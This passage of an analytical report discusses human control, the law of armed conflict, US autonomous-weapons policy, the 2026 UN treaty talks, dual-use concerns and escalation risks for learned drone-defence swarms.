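A commander who cannot approve each shot can still authorise the system to engage only uncrewed aircraft inside a given block of airspace. In choosing the block, the commander considers whether friendly drones use it, whether airliners cross it, and who lives underneath.

A time limit reduces the chance that the situation changes while an authorisation is still in force. If a friendly aircraft strays into the block once every five hours on average, a ten-minute authorisation has about a 3% chance of coinciding with a visit, while one that lasts all day will almost certainly coincide with several.

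Under a veto, the system displays its next target and fires unless the operator stops it. This need not add much delay, because the operator can decide while the effector turns towards the target, which can take up to two seconds in Palmas's simulation. But nobody can read 33 targets in four seconds, whether to approve or veto them. A veto is more useful when it covers a whole group, such as everything coming from the west, or one drone that the operator already suspects is friendly.

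A swarm-level policy like Demir and Ure's makes a veto even harder, because it doesn't specify individual targets for the operator to reject. The operator could recall a group or shrink the area, but could not protect a particular aircraft without writing that protection into the software.

Jamming can disable a veto, which needs a radio link to the drones, and an area limit, which needs each drone to know its own position. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, so it still works when a swarm has lost both radio and satellite positioning.

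The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours such limits. Its recommendations, as summarised by the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022), would restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, duration, geographic scope, scale and situations of use, and set requirements for how people interact with it. For a defending swarm, a limit on scale could be a maximum number of interceptions, after which the system would need new authorisation.

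### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict binds defenders too. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts violence against an adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence", so a crew that shoots down a drone must follow the same rules as one that bombs a bridge. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts the three main rules in some form as customary law.

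The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. An armed drone on its way to a target is a military objective with nobody on board, so it is about the easiest case for this rule. Identifying it as an armed drone is harder. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people aboard. The rule protects civilians, so it does not generally cover mistakes like those of the Patriot crews, who killed airmen on their own side.

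Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Shooting down a drone above a block of flats may drop its warhead on the flats. The defender can usually justify this because the drone would have done more harm at its target, but the justification is less clear when the drone is heading for an empty depot.

The law does not specify how to weigh deaths against the loss of a depot, but a reward function must include a number for this, just as it must include a penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft. In choosing that number, the designer makes a legal judgement in advance for every later attack, because the policy will apply the same weighting whatever the depot contains. A reward function that leaves out debris gives the deaths it causes a weight of zero.

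Precaution requires a force to do what is feasible to verify its targets, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. What is feasible depends on the time available. Four seconds leaves little time for verification, so most of it has to be done earlier, using flight plans, identification codes and closed airspace. A defence that can choose where to meet the attack, like Uzun and Üre's, should prefer fields to housing when both would work. Interceptors also have to be able to break off after launch, and the defender should keep launch pads away from homes where it can.

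People also become targets when a defence goes after the attackers' operators. Suppose a system traces a drone's radio signal to its pilot and sends a defending drone there. The pilot may be standing among civilians or trying to surrender, and none of the simulated defences has learned the judgement this requires.

### The American directive

American policy on defence against drones depends largely on whether the target is equipment or a person. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot, and the judgement can come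 hours earlier.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive also requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A defence that retrained each night on the previous attack would therefore need new tests after each retraining.

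Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as the ordinary weapons review, but several kinds of defence are exempt from this approval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists operator-supervised systems that engage equipment to stop "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations. The exemption also covers the defence of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, and of deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

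A learned swarm that guards an air base against drones would fit this exemption well, as long as an operator can step in and stop it. That condition is hard to meet for a swarm advertised as able to keep fighting without radio. Once jamming cuts the radio link, nobody on the ground can stop the swarm, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that it was never operator-supervised.

The directive's categories fit swarms poorly in another way. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If the operator marks an attacking swarm as the group, and the policy only decides which defender takes which drone, the defence might count as semi-autonomous and face lighter requirements. If the same software classified the group as hostile without the operator, it would be autonomous.

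The Department of Defense has widened the exemption. The 2012 version allowed human-supervised systems to defend manned installations and platforms, but not to select people as targets. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, since a system protecting the robot does not need senior review if it shoots only at equipment.

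The Pentagon can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

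On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version.

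Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies, especially if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a narrower update of the definitions.

In November Hegseth issued further guidance, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as an attempt to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding anti-drone weapons.

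### Other governments and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context, but accepts that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need a system that fires faster than a person can react. China's 2018 paper for the UN talks describes an unacceptable weapon as one that combines several features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can learn beyond human expectations. A defending swarm with a stop button would fall outside that description even if no person chose its targets.

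Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them.

A treaty looked closer in 2026 than before. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group agreed on elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The ICRC called the group's draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states to launch them at the Review Conference in November (ICRC, 2026).

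*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October. It also describes a draft mandate with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Seven countries had asked for twenty-five days and a draft protocol by the end of 2027.

The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, from the standpoint of the advocacy group Lex International. During the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up "protocol" for "instrument". At about 2 a.m. the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.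 By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The expert group now has until 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

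In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement an achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes them more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

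Until binding international rules on autonomous weapons exist, existing law and national policy govern defensive swarms. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC want to ban two types of autonomous weapon: those that deliberately target people and those whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force. A swarm that attacks only drones is not the first type, but it might be the second.

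### The dispute as it applies to defending swarms

Whether a learned defence is predictable depends on what has to be predicted. A commander may be able to say with confidence that a swarm will strike only small aircraft inside one block of airspace over the next ten minutes, even though nobody, including the network's designer, can say which of fifty drones it will choose at a given moment. Nearly every learned policy would fail a requirement to predict individual choices, but a bounded swarm would meet a requirement to predict only the type of target, the area and the duration. The ICRC's proposal to limit those three things suggests that it has the second requirement in mind for weapons that do not target people.

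The military case for machine speed is strongest against a saturation attack, in which a defence that waits for a person to decide loses the site. Pettyjohn and Campbell call for faster, AI-enabled command for the same reason. The objection is that the shortage of time depends partly on how the defence is designed, because a longer-range radar or an outer ring of interceptors gives people minutes instead of seconds. These measures work against Shaheds, which fly for hours, but would have worked less well in Operation Spiderweb, where the Ukrainians launched small quadcopters from lorries close to the air bases they were attacking.

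ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* raises the concern that users probably will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike. Defenders can answer that they know what kind of thing their system will strike, since it fires only at drones. That answer depends on the classifier being accurate, and American border officers reportedly fired a laser at a party balloon. It also fails if debris falling on a city kills people the sensors were not set up to detect.

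Russia and the United States oppose a treaty partly because they argue that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Most governments at the conference replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind. Both arguments have some merit for defence against drones, because the three rules apply without amendment but do not specify how long an authorisation may last or how much testing a retrained policy needs. A treaty or a stricter national directive could fill these gaps.

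Campaigners also warn that nobody may be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. Defenders of autonomy can answer that the commander who opened the airspace and set the time limit is accountable. That is reasonable if the commander had good information about how the policy behaves, but not if the only evidence was an average over simulated attacks. Requiring a person to launch each weapon would not settle the question of accountability, since a person launched the Patriot missile that hit the Tornado in 2003.

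Some sceptics think that both sides are arguing about something that hardly exists. Tollast's doubts about how far swarms have appeared fit the public record of swarms with learned control, which have competed only in small indoor contests. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons a reality that is spreading fast, but this is compatible with Tollast's doubts because a single drone that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon. According to activists in an ABC News report, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

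### Dual use

Many of the methods in this field would serve an attacker as well as a defender. Nothing in the formula for weapon-target assignment, for example, specifies that the targets are incoming drones rather than buildings. The software would return a plan for either. How far this holds depends on the method:

| Method | Does it depend on who is defending? |
|---|---|
| Allocating drones to targets | No, apart from the values and probabilities |
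| Steering a swarm's density | Barely, since the same equation moves both swarms |
| Race to a protected boundary | The solution contains the best move for both sides |
| Herding and shields | Yes, they rely on attackers that avoid defenders |
| Palmas's trained network | Yes, it has learned one arena with fixed ground effectors |
| Co-training | No, it produces a policy for each side |

Co-training has the clearest dual-use problem, because a laboratory that wants a robust defence has to build a good attacker first, and a better attacker makes the test more useful. The attackers that Llanes and colleagues trained relied on exact positions and a perfect copy of the defence. Those networks would be of limited use to anyone without the same information, but the training method is not limited in this way.

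Publishing code raises a related problem, because others can study the defence it contains. Palmas promises to maintain the released simulator and networks for at least three years. The release contains no learned attacker, since the simulated attackers follow fixed paths. But outsiders can also use the code to check the results.

When attackers and defenders are trained together, a laboratory could publish the defence and the results, keep the trained attackers private, and test other groups' defences against them on request. Outsiders would then have to trust the laboratory's account of how strong its attackers were.

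Controls on large AI models would do little here. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Demir and Ure trained their policy without such a model, in six hours on a laptop, and no company's terms of use would prevent a reader of their paper from training a similar network.

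### Escalation between automated swarms

Two automated defences facing each other across a border could react to each other faster than either government could follow. Suppose each launches 1.2 drones for every drone it detects coming from the other side. An initial launch of ten drones would lead to a launch of 62 after ten rounds. At ten seconds a round, this would take less than two minutes, which might not give anyone time to lower the ratio. If each side launched 0.8 drones for every drone detected, the launches would instead shrink from ten drones to about one over the same ten rounds.

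A purely defensive swarm can also provoke a neighbouring state by intercepting attackers over its territory. Most defences try to meet attackers far from the site. In the earlier example of a defender twice as fast as an attacker 10 km away, they meet 6.7 km out. If the frontier is 5 km in front of the defended line, the interception takes place 1.7 km inside the neighbour's airspace, and the neighbour's own defences may treat the interceptor as an attack. A policy trained on a map without borders will not account for the frontier unless its designers add that limit.

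No public record describes a fight between two automated swarms, so direct evidence is scarce. The nearest experiment is a wargame that the American think tank RAND published in 2020. Experts played out a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had widespread autonomous forces, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game with hypothetical systems, and the players knew that no lives were at risk.

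Shooting down a drone can also carry less risk of escalation, because it kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due to begin, saying that the 150 deaths it might cause would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His decision depended on a person having time to weigh the two losses, which an automated exchange might not allow.
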